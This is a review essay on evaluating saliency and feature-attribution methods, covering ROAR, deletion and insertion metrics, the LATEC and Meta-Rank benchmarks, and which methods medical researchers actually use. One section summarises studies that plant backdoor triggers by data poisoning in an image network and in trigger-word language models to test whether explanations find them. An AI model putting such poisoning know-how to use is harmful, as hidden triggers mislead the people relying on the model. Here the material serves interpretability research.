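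Later experiments support that suspicion. In *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation*, smoothing one method's maps raised its ROAR performance to about the level of Grad-CAM, whose maps are already blurry. Song, Cha and Seo (2023) then showed in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* that the problem is general. Processing a finished map without using the model or the data cannot add information about the model, but it often improved the ROAR score. Blurrier maps tended to do better on all three datasets. This bias may explain part of the large lead of SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad.

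Critics also doubt that ROAR tests explanations of the original model. *GANMEX* (2020) points out that the score comes from a series of retrained models, so it mostly indicates whether a method has found the dataset's key features. Hooker and colleagues had anticipated this objection and argued that if accuracy falls, the missing pixels were very likely informative to the original network too. If accuracy holds, either the network did not use those pixels or the same information is available elsewhere in the image.

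That last possibility is a weakness of ROAR. For the classifier that recognised horse photographs by their source tag, a correct map marks the tag. ROAR would remove the tag and train a new classifier, which could learn to recognise the horse instead. Accuracy would then hardly fall, and the correct map would score badly. ROAR can still help someone who wants to know which pixels are useful for a task, but most users of saliency maps want to know which pixels their own network uses.

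### Can the methods find a planted trigger?

Researchers can also plant a rule in a network themselves, so they know what a correct explanation should show. Lin, Lee and Celik (2021) tested explanations this way in *What Do You See?*, using networks with a "backdoor" or "trojan", a hidden rule that makes the network give a wrong output when a trigger appears in the image. Casper, Li and colleagues (2023) used the same idea in *Benchmarking Interpretability Tools for Deep Neural Networks* to compare many methods at once.

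The researchers continued training an ImageNet network on data in which a few images had a small picture pasted on and a false label. Images with a smiley-face emoji, for example, were labeled "bullfrog". Altering one image in 3,000 was enough to plant each trigger. After training, the pasted-on triggers fooled the network at least 85% of the time, and its accuracy on normal images had dropped by less than two percentage points. When the network calls a photograph with the emoji a bullfrog, the researchers know which pixels are responsible.

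The team ran 16 attribution methods from Captum, a software library, on 100 such images. They scaled each map to run from −1 to 1 and measured its average per-pixel distance from a true map with 1 on the trigger and 0 everywhere else. Most methods usually beat an edge detector, but most almost always lost to a blank map, which scores every pixel 0. Only occlusion frequently beat the blank map.

This result is less damning than it sounds because a blank map is an awkward baseline. The trigger covers 64 × 64 = 4,096 of the image's 50,176 pixels. The blank map is off by 1 on each of those and right on all the others, so its total error is 4,096. Suppose another map marks the trigger perfectly but gives the remaining 46,080 pixels an average score of 0.1. Its error is 4,608, which is higher than the blank map's, although anyone looking at it would spot the trigger at once.

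Casper and colleagues acknowledge that a map can be informative without matching the trigger's exact outline. They also point out that a single bright pixel on the trigger, with nothing else highlighted, would be enough to beat the blank map. A method that loses to the blank map therefore scatters its scores widely, but it may still highlight the trigger.

A later version of the paper, retitled *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, replaced the distance with a correlation, dropped the blank map and added a second network. Occlusion was now the only method that consistently beat the edge detector, though five others, including the plain gradient and LIME, did modestly better than it on average. Under the first score, most methods had beaten the edge detector most of the time. How bad the methods looked as a group depended on the score, but occlusion did best under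 both.

Ten years of newer methods had not improved on occlusion for this task. However, the task suited occlusion because the trigger was a solid square, like the regions that occlusion covers. Casper and colleagues note that occlusion has trouble with very small or very large features and with groups of features. They also warn that planted triggers tend to have an unusually strong link to the output, so they may be much easier to find than real flaws. *Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attribution Methods* (2024) later extended the approach with a set-up meant to be fair to methods that work in different ways.

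The test also assumes that the user already has images containing the trigger. Someone with several misclassified photographs that all contain the same emoji might not need a saliency map to work out what was wrong.

### Do explanations help people predict a model or find its flaws?

The tests so far do not measure whether a map is useful to the person reading it. Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, tested whether explanations helped people predict how a model would behave on new inputs. They compared five methods on text and tabular data. Only LIME is strictly an attribution method. The others included Anchor, which explains a prediction with a rule, and their own method, which explains it by comparison with typical cases.

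The researchers found clear evidence of a benefit in very few cases. LIME helped people predict the model's output for tabular data, and the researchers' own method helped people predict how the output would change for an altered input. Participants' ratings of the explanations did not predict which ones would help, which is a problem for the many user studies that only ask people whether they like an explanation.

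In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (2020), Adebayo, Kim and two other researchers examined a different use of these methods, finding bugs. They tested which methods reveal faults in the training data, faults in the model, and faults that arise when a model meets unfamiliar inputs. The 2018 sanity checks fit into this scheme as tests for the first two. For the third, they found cases in which the map for an unfamiliar image looked much like the map from a model trained on images of that kind, so a developer who judged by eye would have had no warning that the input was unfamiliar to the model. Casper and colleagues cite the study as evidence that attribution methods generally perform poorly at debugging.

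Most tests of debugging assume that the person knows what flaw to look for. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) dropped this assumption in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*. They trained models to rely on an artefact they had added to the images, then tested whether explanations would reveal this reliance to someone who did not know about the artefact. They tested attribution methods, concept-based methods, and methods that identify influential training examples.

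None of the three kinds was effective, and they did especially badly on artefacts that are hard to see, such as a blurred background. Attribution methods also raised false alarms, indicating that a model relied on an artefact when it did not. This may be the more damaging result in practice, since a developer could spend weeks fixing a model that had nothing wrong with it.

*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022), a reply published the same year, argued in its subtitle that some explanations may be effective for this purpose. It proposed scoring any type of explanation by comparing models that rely on the artefact with models that do not. Both papers can be right if the explanations contain a detectable trace of the artefact that a person would overlook. Such a trace would be of little use to someone checking a single model, who has no clean copy to compare it with.

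These findings also limit what we can conclude from LRP's success with the horse photographs. The source tag was easy to recognise once a map highlighted it, but a network's reliance on blurred backgrounds would have been much harder to detect.

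## Do the benchmark suites for attribution agree with one another?

Each of the first independent tests checked attribution methods in one way. In the early 2020s researchers began collecting such tests into software toolkits, and by 2024 two teams had used large collections of tests to rank methods across many models and datasets. The two teams' rankings conflict much more often than they agree, mainly because the scores they are based on conflict.

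### What the toolkits offer

*BEExAI* (Sithakoul, Meftah and Feutry, 2024) surveys the existing toolkits before presenting its own. Quantus, by Hedström and colleagues, is the largest, with 37 metrics, though several overlap or are versions of the same metric, and users supply their own data and models. OpenXAI, by Agarwal and colleagues, has 22 metrics and publishes leaderboards. BEExAI uses only nine metrics, to avoid redundancy, and applies them to about fifty datasets. *XAI-Units* (Lee, Wong and colleagues, 2025) instead checks explanations against the known workings of small networks built for the purpose.

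| Toolkit | Metrics | Data supplied | Published comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantus | 37 | none | none |
| OpenXAI | 22 | real and synthetic tables | leaderboards for six datasets |
| BEExAI | 9 | about 50 real tables | results for neural networks and a tree-based model |
| XAI-Units | a default for each test | synthetic tables, images and text, with matching models | results for each test, no overall ranking |

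Most of the metrics are proxies for faithfulness, robustness (whether the explanation stays stable under small changes to the input) or complexity (whether it concentrates on a few features). A toolkit such as Quantus saves researchers from programming each metric themselves, but they can still choose which metrics and data to use, so they can easily run all 37 metrics and report only the favourable ones. ImageNet's organisers, by contrast, fixed the data and the score for every contestant.

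### How deletion and insertion scores work

Deletion and insertion are among the most popular faithfulness metrics. For deletion, the software replaces the highest-scoring pixels with some neutral value, a few at a time, and records the model's output f after each step. For insertion, it starts from an image made entirely of the neutral value and restores the highest-scoring pixels first. Over L steps, the scores are

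deletion = (1/L) × Σₖ f(image with its top k pixels replaced)

insertion = (1/L) × Σₖ f(blank image with the top k pixels restored)

A good map should have a low deletion score and a high insertion score. If a classifier's "horse" output falls to 0.4, 0.2 and 0.1 over three deletion steps, the deletion score is the average, 0.23. A map that produces 0.8, 0.5 and 0.1 scores 0.47, which is worse. Researchers also run deletion with the least relevant pixels first, in which case the output should stay high for as long as possible.

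To measure faithfulness by deleting pixels, researchers must choose how many to delete, whether to delete single pixels or whole patches, and what to put in their place. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics* (Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues, 2019) was among the first papers to test how much these choices matter. Its approach comes from psychological testing, where a test is valid if it measures what it is meant to measure and reliable if it gives consistent results. Nobody can check a faithfulness metric's validity directly without ground truth, but an unreliable metric cannot be valid.

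They treated each image as an examiner who uses the metric to rank the attribution methods, and measured how well the examiners agreed with a statistic called Krippendorff's α:

α = 1 − (observed disagreement) / (disagreement expected by chance)

An α of 1 means every image produces the same ranking, and an α of 0 means the rankings are random. The team used one network trained on CIFAR-10, four attribution methods and an edge detector. They tested deletion in both orders and a second metric, which changes one pixel at a time and correlates the change in output with the pixel's score. They replaced pixels with either the average colour or random colours.

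Tomsett and colleagues found that the metrics could be unreliable from image to image and did not seem to measure the same thing. The results also depended on the values used to replace pixels and the order in which pixels were replaced. The paper concluded that rankings based on these metrics can be untrustworthy. A method that scores best on average may therefore be a poor choice for explaining a particular image.

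One small network is weak evidence, but *Evaluating Feature Attribution Methods in the Image Domain* (Gevaert, Rousseau and colleagues, 2022) found much the same with 14 methods, eight datasets and more metrics. Most pairs of metrics were only weakly correlated, and most metrics ranked the methods inconsistently from image to image. Results also depended on the dataset. DeepSHAP, a slower version of DeepLIFT that averages over many reference inputs, beat DeepLIFT on 60% to 80% of ImageNet images by most metrics, but lost on most images of handwritten digits by almost all of them.

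Gevaert and colleagues therefore advise developers to run a small pilot on their own data, drop the metrics with a low α, and keep a few that are not too correlated with each other. This would remove noisy metrics but not biased ones, because a metric that always scored the blurrier map higher could still have an excellent α. *Classification Metrics for Image Explanations* (2024), which applies the same kind of reliability check to its own metrics, also treats reliability as necessary but not sufficient for validity.

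### What should replace a deleted pixel?

Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2024) examined the choice of replacement more closely in *Back to the Baseline*, a manuscript posted in December 2025. They computed deletion scores for more than 15 attribution methods on over 2,000 ImageNet images, using replacements such as zeros, average colours, noise, shuffled pixels and partly filtered images. The methods' ranking changed greatly with the replacement for both a convolutional network and a vision transformer, a newer design that processes an image as a set of patches.

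Deletion tests can rank the same two explanations of the same model differently because they define deletion differently. Suppose a linear model's output is 3x₁ + x₂ and the input is (1, 5), so the output is 8. The gradient ranks x₁ first, 3 to 1, while input times gradient ranks x₂ first, 5 to 3. If deletion sets a feature to zero, deleting x₂ first gives outputs of 3 and 0, and deleting x₁ first gives 5 and 0. Input times gradient scores better because the output falls faster. If deletion instead lowers a feature by 1, as slightly darkening a pixel would, deleting x₁ first gives 5 and 4, and deleting x₂ first gives 7 and 4, so the gradient scores better.

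Picard and colleagues prove that, for any linear model, input times gradient, integrated gradients, occlusion and RISE all get the best possible deletion score when features are replaced with zero. They also state that the gradient and SmoothGrad are optimal when random noise between 0 and 1 is added instead. The second proof seems to contain a sign error. Adding a positive number to a feature with a positive weight raises the output, so perturbing features in the reverse of the gradient's order gives the lowest deletion score. Their main point still holds, because the best order depends only on the weights under noise, but on the weights times the inputs under zeros.

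Insertion rankings looked much more stable on the convolutional network, but this was because insertion relies on images unlike those used in training. It begins with an image made only of replacement values, and on average 80% of the insertion score came from images that the team classed as far from the training data. A method can score well by quickly making a strange image look normal to the network, whichever replacement made it strange. Blücher and colleagues had proposed subtracting the deletion score from the insertion score to get consistent rankings, but Picard and colleagues found that these rankings still changed when they tried more replacements.

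Better replacements for the deleted parts of an image are hard to find. Those that removed more information also produced stranger images. A generative model can fill the gap realistically but leave the evidence in place. If a classifier recognises a husky by the snow behind it and the snow is deleted, the generative model fills the gap with more snow. Picard and colleagues propose a replacement computed separately for each network, an image that produces almost no activity in the network's second-to-last layer. This image removed more information than alternatives that looked equally strange. But because each network has its own replacement, the method does not give a common standard for comparing results across networks.

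Gevaert and colleagues had seemed to find that the choice of replacement for deleted pixels matters less. On ImageNet, deletion scores computed with an average colour, a blur and random colours had correlations of 0.75 to 0.87. These correlations measure whether the same images score high under two replacements when the attribution method is held fixed. They could be high just because the network is very sure about some images, whichever method made the map. Picard and colleagues compared the rankings of methods that a benchmark produces. Gevaert and colleagues also deleted at most 15% of the pixels, which avoids the strangest images that deletion can produce.

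### LATEC: 17 methods and 20 metrics

Most earlier comparisons used only a few metrics. Klein, Lüth and colleagues (2024), in *Navigating the Maze of Explainable AI*, built LATEC to find out how much this mattered. They tested 17 methods on images, three-dimensional medical scans and point clouds, which represent an object as a set of points in space. For each kind of data they used three datasets and three network designs. They scored the methods on 11 faithfulness, six robustness and three complexity metrics. Some methods work only on some designs, which left 7,560 combinations of method, metric, dataset and model. The raw scores have no common scale, so they ranked the methods on each metric and compared the ranks.

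Metrics for the same property often gave a method conflicting ranks. On images, occlusion ranked third of 17 methods on region perturbation, a faithfulness metric that replaces patches, but sixteenth on pixel flipping, which replaces single pixels. This is understandable because occlusion scores whole patches, but an inventor could truthfully cite either result. LRP attention, a method for transformers, ranked first on three faithfulness metrics and last on another.

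The team also tested whether the metrics for each property agreed about a method significantly more than random rankings would. They did in a large majority of cases for KernelSHAP, DeepSHAP and expected gradients, but in only about 27% of cases for occlusion, input times gradient, DeepLIFT and Score-CAM (a relative of Grad-CAM). Metrics could also agree that a method performed poorly, as when most faithfulness metrics ranked KernelSHAP near the bottom on images.

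No method ranked high on everything. Klein and colleagues recommend starting with expected gradients, a variant of integrated gradients, because it was consistently among the best for faithfulness and robustness. None of the 18 earlier studies they surveyed had tested it, which is the kind of oversight a shared benchmark should prevent. Gevaert and colleagues, whose study was not among the 18, had included it two years earlier, though.

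The recommendation has exceptions. On point clouds, expected gradients had an average faithfulness rank of 8.0 out of 14, which is about the middle. On images, DeepSHAP had a slightly better average faithfulness rank than expected gradients, which came last on all three complexity metrics. The complexity result may not matter much, because those metrics treat every pixel separately, so Grad-CAM's compact patches scored as more complex than maps of scattered dots. Klein and colleagues themselves advise caution about these metrics.

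The 18 studies had reached contradictory conclusions about Grad-CAM. In LATEC, it was average on faithfulness and good on robustness for images, but poor on both for medical scans. A robust map can still be wrong, since one that always highlighted a strip of the image the model ignores would be very stable. LATEC also found that neither SmoothGrad nor VarGrad substantially improved faithfulness, which contradicts the ROAR result.

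Klein and colleagues propose using many metrics and reporting how much they disagree as well as the average rank. This is better than relying on one or two metrics, but the 11 faithfulness metrics are not independent. At least five delete features in order of importance and differ in details such as the size of the deleted pieces or what replaces them. An average therefore gives more weight to whichever idea has the most variants. LATEC also compares methods only with one another, so the top-ranked method could still be unfaithful.

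### Meta-Rank: the same methods in 26 settings

*Navigating the Maze* mainly varied the metric. *On the Evaluation Consistency of Attribution-based Explanations* introduced the Meta-Rank benchmark at a computer-vision conference in 2024. Meta-Rank uses only deletion and varies the setting. The paper tested eight methods on six convolutional networks and four datasets: general photographs, food, places and satellite images. It deleted pixels in both orders, most relevant first and least relevant first. Not every network was paired with every dataset, so there were 26 test cases, each with its own ranking of the methods.

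They then correlated the rankings from pairs of cases that differed in one respect, counting correlations above 0.8 as strong agreement.

| What differed | Pairs compared | Pairs in strong agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Network | 18 | 2 |
| Dataset | 18 | 5 |
| Order of deletion | 9 | 0 |

The threshold is demanding, because with eight methods, swapping two that are three places apart lowers the correlation to 0.79. But some changes were large. On one network design, guided backpropagation did very well for ImageNet photographs and third worst for food photographs. The team also tried ROAD, a more elaborate way of filling in deleted pixels that Rong and colleagues had designed to make the two deletion orders agree. In the four cases tested, no pair of rankings agreed strongly.

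The rankings did stay stable as a network trained. The team ranked the methods on copies of the network saved at four points in its training. The last three rankings were almost identical, and the earliest differed only slightly more. So the differences between settings are probably not random noise, and each combination of network, data and deletion order seems to favour certain methods consistently.

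Meta-Rank builds a single leaderboard by counting how often each method beats each of the others across the 26 cases. It then finds the scores that best fit all the pairs, where a method that beats another in a share P of the cases should score log(P/(1 − P)) higher. Input times gradient came first with 2.32, followed by integrated gradients with 2.07 and DeepLIFT with 1.08. The deconvnet came last with −3.97. The gap of 0.25 between the top two corresponds to winning about 56% of the cases, so their order means little to someone with one network to explain.

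Of the six methods that both LATEC and Meta-Rank tested, input times gradient had the best overall faithfulness result in each, counting only LATEC's results on images. But the two suites rank the gradient and guided backpropagation differently. Integrated gradients came second in Meta-Rank, but it did worse than a random ordering of pixels in the earlier ROAR benchmark.

The suites also disagree about whether rankings hold across datasets and networks. Klein and colleagues report that they mostly did, with exceptions such as LRP and the Grad-CAM family. LATEC included some methods that did badly almost everywhere on images, such as LIME and KernelSHAP, and these would make any two rankings look more alike. Meta-Rank's methods are mostly closely related, so their order can easily change. This difference in methods may explain much of the conflict, though neither team tested it. Gevaert and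 colleagues also found that results depended on the dataset, so the top method in a published benchmark may not rank first on a user's own network.

### Tests with a built-in answer

To find out which proxy metric is right, researchers need cases in which they know part of the answer, like the planted triggers that Casper and colleagues used. They cannot find out by adding more proxy metrics.

One approach joins several photographs into a grid. An ordinary classifier takes the whole grid as input, so a map for "cat" that highlights the photograph of a dog is not necessarily wrong, since the classifier might be using something in that photograph. A stricter design gives each photograph its own classifier head, the last part of a network that turns internal activity into class scores, and connects it only to that photograph. The other photographs then cannot affect the head's output, so a method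 that assigns them influence is certainly wrong. The test cannot show whether the method has marked the right pixels inside the correct photograph.

Synthetic scenes look more natural. In 2019, Yang and Kim pasted objects into photographs of places and trained networks to recognise either the object or the place. Lee and colleagues' XAI-Units similarly places geometric shapes or dinosaurs on textured backgrounds. When every shape appeared equally often on every background, three gradient-based methods put 94% to 96% of their scores for a convolutional network inside the shape. When certain shapes tended to appear on certain backgrounds, the figure fell to between 50% and 53%, as it should if the network had started to use the background.

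For a vision transformer trained on the balanced scenes, however, the same methods put only 68% to 71% inside the shape. Lee and colleagues suspect that the transformer uses more of the background because its design does not favour local patterns. The attributions could equally be wrong. The test can't show which explanation is right, because its designers know where the shape is but not how a trained network recognises it.

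Their unit tests avoid this problem by setting each network's weights by hand to produce one simple behaviour. In one network, a feature matters precisely when its value is zero, as a heart rate of zero would in a model of heart disease. Input times gradient multiplies the gradient by that zero, so it misses the feature. Its average squared error was 11.9, while most of the other methods had no error. In another network, where one feature can cancel the effect of a second, the gradient-based methods had an error of 0.175 and a method that estimates Shapley values by sampling had an error of 0.055.

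The tests also exposed a bug in the Captum library's implementation of DeepLIFT. The method did very badly on a network with some irrelevant features, scoring 62.9 on an error measure where zero is perfect. Lee and colleagues found that Captum applied a correction step in the wrong place, and moving the step reduced the error to zero. Benchmarks rank implementations rather than the formulas in the original papers, so some of the poor results published for DeepLIFT may come from a similar bug.

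A hand-built network has a single correct attribution only when every reasonable definition of influence gives the same answer, as when a feature has no connection to the output. In other cases, the correct answer depends on the definition chosen. Lee and colleagues derived most of their correct answers by replacing features with a reference value, usually zero. When features interact, Shapley values may split the credit differently, and the difference counts as error even if the method computed exactly what it was designed to.

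The results may not carry over to ordinary networks either, as Lee and colleagues acknowledge. When they trained networks on the same tasks, the error of integrated gradients on the task with cancelling features fell from 0.175 to 0.060, and the sampling method no longer had a clear lead. They think trained networks spread the cancellation over many units, so the gradient is less likely to vanish completely.

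The pattern was different in language models trained to give a fixed response to a trigger word. On a model that responded very reliably, deleting each word and measuring the change gave a perfect score of 1.00. On a version that kept more of its normal abilities, the same method scored 0.08. The five methods ranked in the same order on both models, but a user of the second model would have learned little from even the best of them.

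### Does a theorem rule out a single ranking?

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, asked what a user can infer from attribution scores about how a model behaves when one feature changes. Their main theorem covers methods that are both complete and linear. A method is complete if its scores add up to the model's output minus its average output on the reference inputs. It is linear if, whenever the model is a sum of separate functions of each feature, a feature's score depends only on its own function. Integrated gradients and SHAP have both properties, but the plain gradient is not complete.

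The theorem has two assumptions:

- The feature can vary continuously around the input, and at least some of the reference inputs have values of that feature outside the range the user is asking about. A black image or a typical training set usually meets this condition.
- The set of possible models is rich enough to contain many different continuations of the same local behaviour, built from straight segments. Neural networks with ReLU units and a reasonable size meet this one, but linear models don't.

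Under these assumptions, a user who sees only the scores cannot be sure of beating random guessing on questions such as whether raising a feature would raise the output. Someone who answers "yes" at random with probability p is right in a share p of the cases where the answer is yes and 1 − p of those where it is no. The two shares add up to 1, and no way of reading the scores guarantees a higher total across all possible models.

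A loan model with one feature, income, shows the reason. Suppose the loan score is 0 at an income of zero, the reference input, and 5 at the applicant's income. A method that satisfies completeness must then attribute 5 to income. The attribution is the same whether the loan score is rising at the applicant's income or peaked at a lower income and is now falling, so it doesn't show whether earning more would help. The gradient at the applicant's income would show whether a small raise would help, but not whether a large one would.

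This is a worst-case result, and trained networks might be better behaved. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore also showed failures on average over a family of polynomial models, and in experiments on eight tabular and image datasets. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) calls the theorem unsurprising because, it argues, a simple linear summary can't capture a complicated model, and it offers its own impossibility result for much simpler functions with correlated features. But the gradient is as simple a summary as integrated gradients, and it correctly describes the effect of small changes to the input. The failures arise partly because completeness makes the scores depend on what the model does far from the input.

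The theorem still allows researchers to rank methods for a stated purpose. If the question is whether a small increase in income would raise the loan score, for example, they can rank methods by how often each gives the correct answer. But the theorem undermines a ranking without a stated purpose. The gradient is better for the income question, while integrated gradients is better for dividing up the difference between this applicant and a reference case. Neither is better overall, and averaging over 20 metrics or 26 settings doesn't change that.

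Stating the purpose can also show that no attribution method is needed. A bank can find out whether a higher income would help by running the model again with a higher income. Bilodeau and colleagues found that repeatedly querying a model in this way can outperform many complex attribution methods. A benchmark for a specific question should therefore include direct queries as a baseline, and a method that performs worse than this baseline is of little use for that question.

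## Did the benchmarks change which attribution methods people use?

If the benchmarks had changed practice, users would have moved from methods that did badly to methods that did well after the results appeared. ImageNet had that kind of effect, with almost every contestant switching to deep networks within two years of the 2012 contest. For attribution, a fair check has to compare methods that suit the same kind of data. Otherwise, a boom in research on tabular data such as hospital records would look like a shift in preference toward whichever method people use on tables.

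The Google Brain tests appeared in 2018, early enough to influence most of the studies discussed below. LATEC and Meta-Rank, which ranked methods on a much larger scale, appeared only in 2024, so few of those studies could have taken them into account.

Good figures on use over time are scarce. The best evidence comes from literature reviews that include counts of the methods used in a set of published studies. These counts usually don't show whether use was rising or falling, and most of the reviews concern medicine.

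### Grad-CAM for images, SHAP for tables

Grad-CAM is the dominant explanation method in research on medical images. Al-Hammad, Khatatbeh and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable artificial intelligence in dental imaging*, reviewed 61 studies that used explanation methods 76 times in all. Grad-CAM accounted for 36 of those uses (47%), which would be 59% as a share of studies. Bhati, Nahata and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) for 3D Medical Imaging*, found Grad-CAM or a close relative in 21 of 32 studies of three-dimensional scans (66%). Goodmaker, Bhandari and colleagues (2026), in *A scoping review of AI in the classification of oral cancer*, found a similar preference for Grad-CAM in research on photographs of the mouth.

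SHAP is the most used attribution method where the input is a list of numbers. Hettikankanamage, Shafiabady and colleagues (2025), in *eXplainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, examined 44 articles from highly ranked journals in civil engineering, healthcare, energy, finance and other fields, and found SHAP in 35 of them. The team excluded studies that offered only a heatmap, so Grad-CAM could not have ranked high even if it were popular.

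Two other reviews mix different kinds of data or methods. *Explainable AI in healthcare* covers diagnosis and rehabilitation as well as imaging. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* covers only studies in which clinicians judged the explanations, and lists 33 methods used 101 times in total.

| Review | Studies | Most used methods |
|---|---|---|
| Al-Hammad and colleagues | 61 on dental images, 2022–2026 | Grad-CAM 36, attention maps 9, SHAP 6 |
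| Bhati and colleagues | 32 on 3D medical scans, 2018–2026 | Grad-CAM and relatives 21, LRP 5 |
| Goodmaker and colleagues | 127 on mouth photographs, 2015–2025, of which 47 used any explanation method | Grad-CAM 31, attention maps 5, SHAP 3 |
| *Which explainable AI methods* | 51 on medical images with clinicians as judges, 2019–2025 | Grad-CAM 20, SHAP 9, integrated gradients 6, LIME 6 |
| Hettikankanamage and colleagues | 44 on prediction from numerical data, 2017–2023 | SHAP 35, LIME 10 |
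| *Explainable AI in healthcare* | 36 on imaging, diagnosis and rehabilitation | SHAP about 21, Grad-CAM about 12, LIME about 11 |

*Explainable AI in Cancer Imaging* (Fotopoulos, Ladakis and colleagues, 2026), the largest medical review, shows the same division within a single field. It examined 371 studies from 2017 to 2024. Of the 46 studies on mammograms, 19 used Grad-CAM and 3 used SHAP. Of the 139 on CT scans, 50 used SHAP and 29 used Grad-CAM. SHAP is probably more common in CT research because many cancer researchers convert a scan into measurements, such as a tumour's shape and texture, and give the model those instead of the image.

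Fotopoulos and colleagues also report one of the few trends over time. Heatmap methods such as Grad-CAM were the most common at first, but SHAP increasingly rivalled them and led in some years. The tests can't easily explain this shift, because Grad-CAM had passed the 2018 sanity checks and LATEC later ranked KernelSHAP near the bottom on images. The shift could simply mean that more researchers were feeding measurements to their models. More than half of the 371 studies date from 2024, so the figures for the early years rest on few papers.

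There is less evidence outside medicine, but it suggests the same conclusion. *Multiplex coupling* (2026) maps the references in 3,629 articles with explainable AI in their titles. Articles on brain tumours and plant diseases drew on the papers that introduced Grad-CAM and its predecessor, CAM. Articles on financial fraud and on XGBoost, a popular tree-based model for tabular data, drew on a different group of references.

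*Rule of Thumb* (2026) reports that 39 of 56 papers using explanations for scientific discovery relied on SHAP. That share is probably too high, because the search terms included "SHAP" but no rival method. *A Perspective on Explainable Artificial Intelligence Methods* (2023) compares the GitHub stars of ten explanation tools. SHAP and LIME had the most, and their totals were still growing. But people rarely remove stars, so almost any tool's total grows, even if its share of users doesn't.

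All these counts leave out researchers who never tried explanation methods or gave up on them, including any who decided not to publish a heatmap after reading the critical tests. Of the 213 studies in *A systematic review of machine learning approaches for MRI-based brain tumor analysis*, only 40 used an explanation method.

### How do people say they choose?

Moshkovitz and colleagues asked 34 researchers and practitioners why they had picked a particular method. Respondents could give several reasons, and 53% said the method was easy to implement or well documented, 47% said it was popular, and only 29% (ten people) said rigorous research and testing backed it. Twenty-four of the 34 had used attribution in the project they described, and their 24 mentions of specific methods were spread over 16 techniques.

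Even those ten may not have had benchmarks in mind, since a theorem about Shapley values also counts as rigorous research. But the survey may make the respondents look more careless than they were, because it listed four reasons, the fourth being a user-friendly interface, and none was that the method suited the data or the model. Someone who chose SHAP because it suited their tabular data and tree-based model would have had to tick a different reason.

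About 71% of the respondents worked at universities and 18% in industry. University researchers are more likely than most users to have read the critical papers, so benchmarks may influence users in general even less. Yet 24% of the respondents said they had not known which method to choose, and 44% had not known how to check the quality of an explanation. A team unsure which method to choose could use a benchmark to decide if the results clearly favored one. Three-quarters of the respondents nevertheless said explanations had helped them moderately or significantly.

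The survey also included nine people who used only models simple enough to read directly, such as small decision trees, and six of them cited rigorous research as a reason for their choice. Nine is too few to generalise from, but the contrast suggests that people do cite research when they think it supports their choice.

Use was spread over 16 techniques in the survey, but Grad-CAM dominated in the medical reviews. Two-thirds of the survey's respondents were in computer science or related fields, and they described many kinds of projects, while the medical studies mostly explain one type of network on one type of image. Neither group has settled on a method because it performed best in tests.

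### Use compared with test results

The next table shows test results alongside the number of uses in two of the reviews, both of which cover images. The clinician review has 101 uses in total, and the dental review has 76.

| Method | Test results on images | Uses, clinician review | Uses, dental review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | passed the 2018 sanity checks; average faithfulness on photographs and poor on medical scans in LATEC | 20 | 36 |
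| SHAP | KernelSHAP near the bottom in LATEC, DeepSHAP near the top | 9 | 6 |
| LIME | poor in LATEC | 6 | 2 |
| Integrated gradients | second in Meta-Rank; worse than random in ROAR | 6 | 2 |
| Occlusion | best at finding planted triggers; ranks from third to sixteenth in LATEC | 2 | 2 |
| Guided backpropagation | failed the 2018 sanity checks; did better in some later tests | 2 | 0 |
| Expected gradients | LATEC's recommended starting point | 0 | 0 |

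Grad-CAM's popularity is consistent with its passing an early test, but people also kept using it where it had an obvious handicap. Bhati and colleagues consider a scan 128 voxels (three-dimensional pixels) long on each side. A network that halves the resolution four times ends with an 8 × 8 × 8 grid, and Grad-CAM gives each cell one score, which therefore covers 16 × 16 × 16 = 4,096 voxels. If a voxel is a millimetre across, that is about four cubic centimetres of tissue, enough to hide a small lesion. Enlarging the map makes it smoother but cannot restore the lost detail. This limitation was clear without a benchmark, yet two-thirds of the studies of three-dimensional scans still used Grad-CAM or a related method.

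Poor results on images are not a good reason to stop using LIME and KernelSHAP on tables. Both methods estimate scores from a sample of altered inputs, which is easier with twenty columns than with thousands of pixels. Results were also better in Hase and Bansal's tests of LIME and Dinu and colleagues' tests of SHAP, which had people work with tables.

Critics had also found problems with the methods on tabular data. Hettikankanamage and colleagues list several, including SHAP's known problems with correlated features and LIME's tendency to sometimes explain the same case differently from one run to the next. None of the studies they reviewed included a structured test of whether the explanations helped users. Researchers also use the two methods on other kinds of data, and together they account for 15 of the 101 uses in the clinician review. Some of the nine uses labelled "SHAP" may be versions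 other than KernelSHAP.

**Guided backpropagation** is the method most likely to have lost users because of a test. It failed the most famous one and is now rarely used. Both of its uses in the clinician review come from studies that ran at least five methods, so apparently no team in that review relied on it alone. But without figures from before 2018, we can't tell from its low count whether use declined, and Grad-CAM, which appeared in 2016, might have displaced it anyway. Users who followed the tests closely would also have had reason to reconsider dropping it once later, more favourable results appeared.

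Neither review lists any use of expected gradients. Klein and colleagues recommended the method only in 2024, so it may be too early to expect an effect. Some use may also go unrecognized, because the SHAP software package includes expected gradients under the name GradientExplainer, and a researcher who ran it might report only "SHAP".

The use of integrated gradients isn't evidence for or against the influence of benchmarks, because benchmarks give conflicting results about the method. Because of such conflicts, even a radiology team that had read everything published by 2024 would have found support for several different choices.

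### Why did the old favourites last?

The type of data explains the broad division between methods. Grad-CAM needs the feature maps of an image network, so it doesn't work on ordinary tables. SHAP can explain any model, but people mostly use it on tables. *Explainable artificial intelligence in breast cancer detection and risk prediction* (2024) found SHAP in 13 of about 30 studies, none of which used it to explain a deep network. In Hettikankanamage and colleagues' sample, 19 of the 35 SHAP studies explained XGBoost models. People also favor versatile methods. Researchers who apply AI to software engineering work with source code, text and tables, and *A Systematic Literature Review on Explainability for Machine/Deep Learning-based Software Engineering Research* (2024) attributes the popularity of LIME, SHAP and similar methods in that field to their ability to handle all three.

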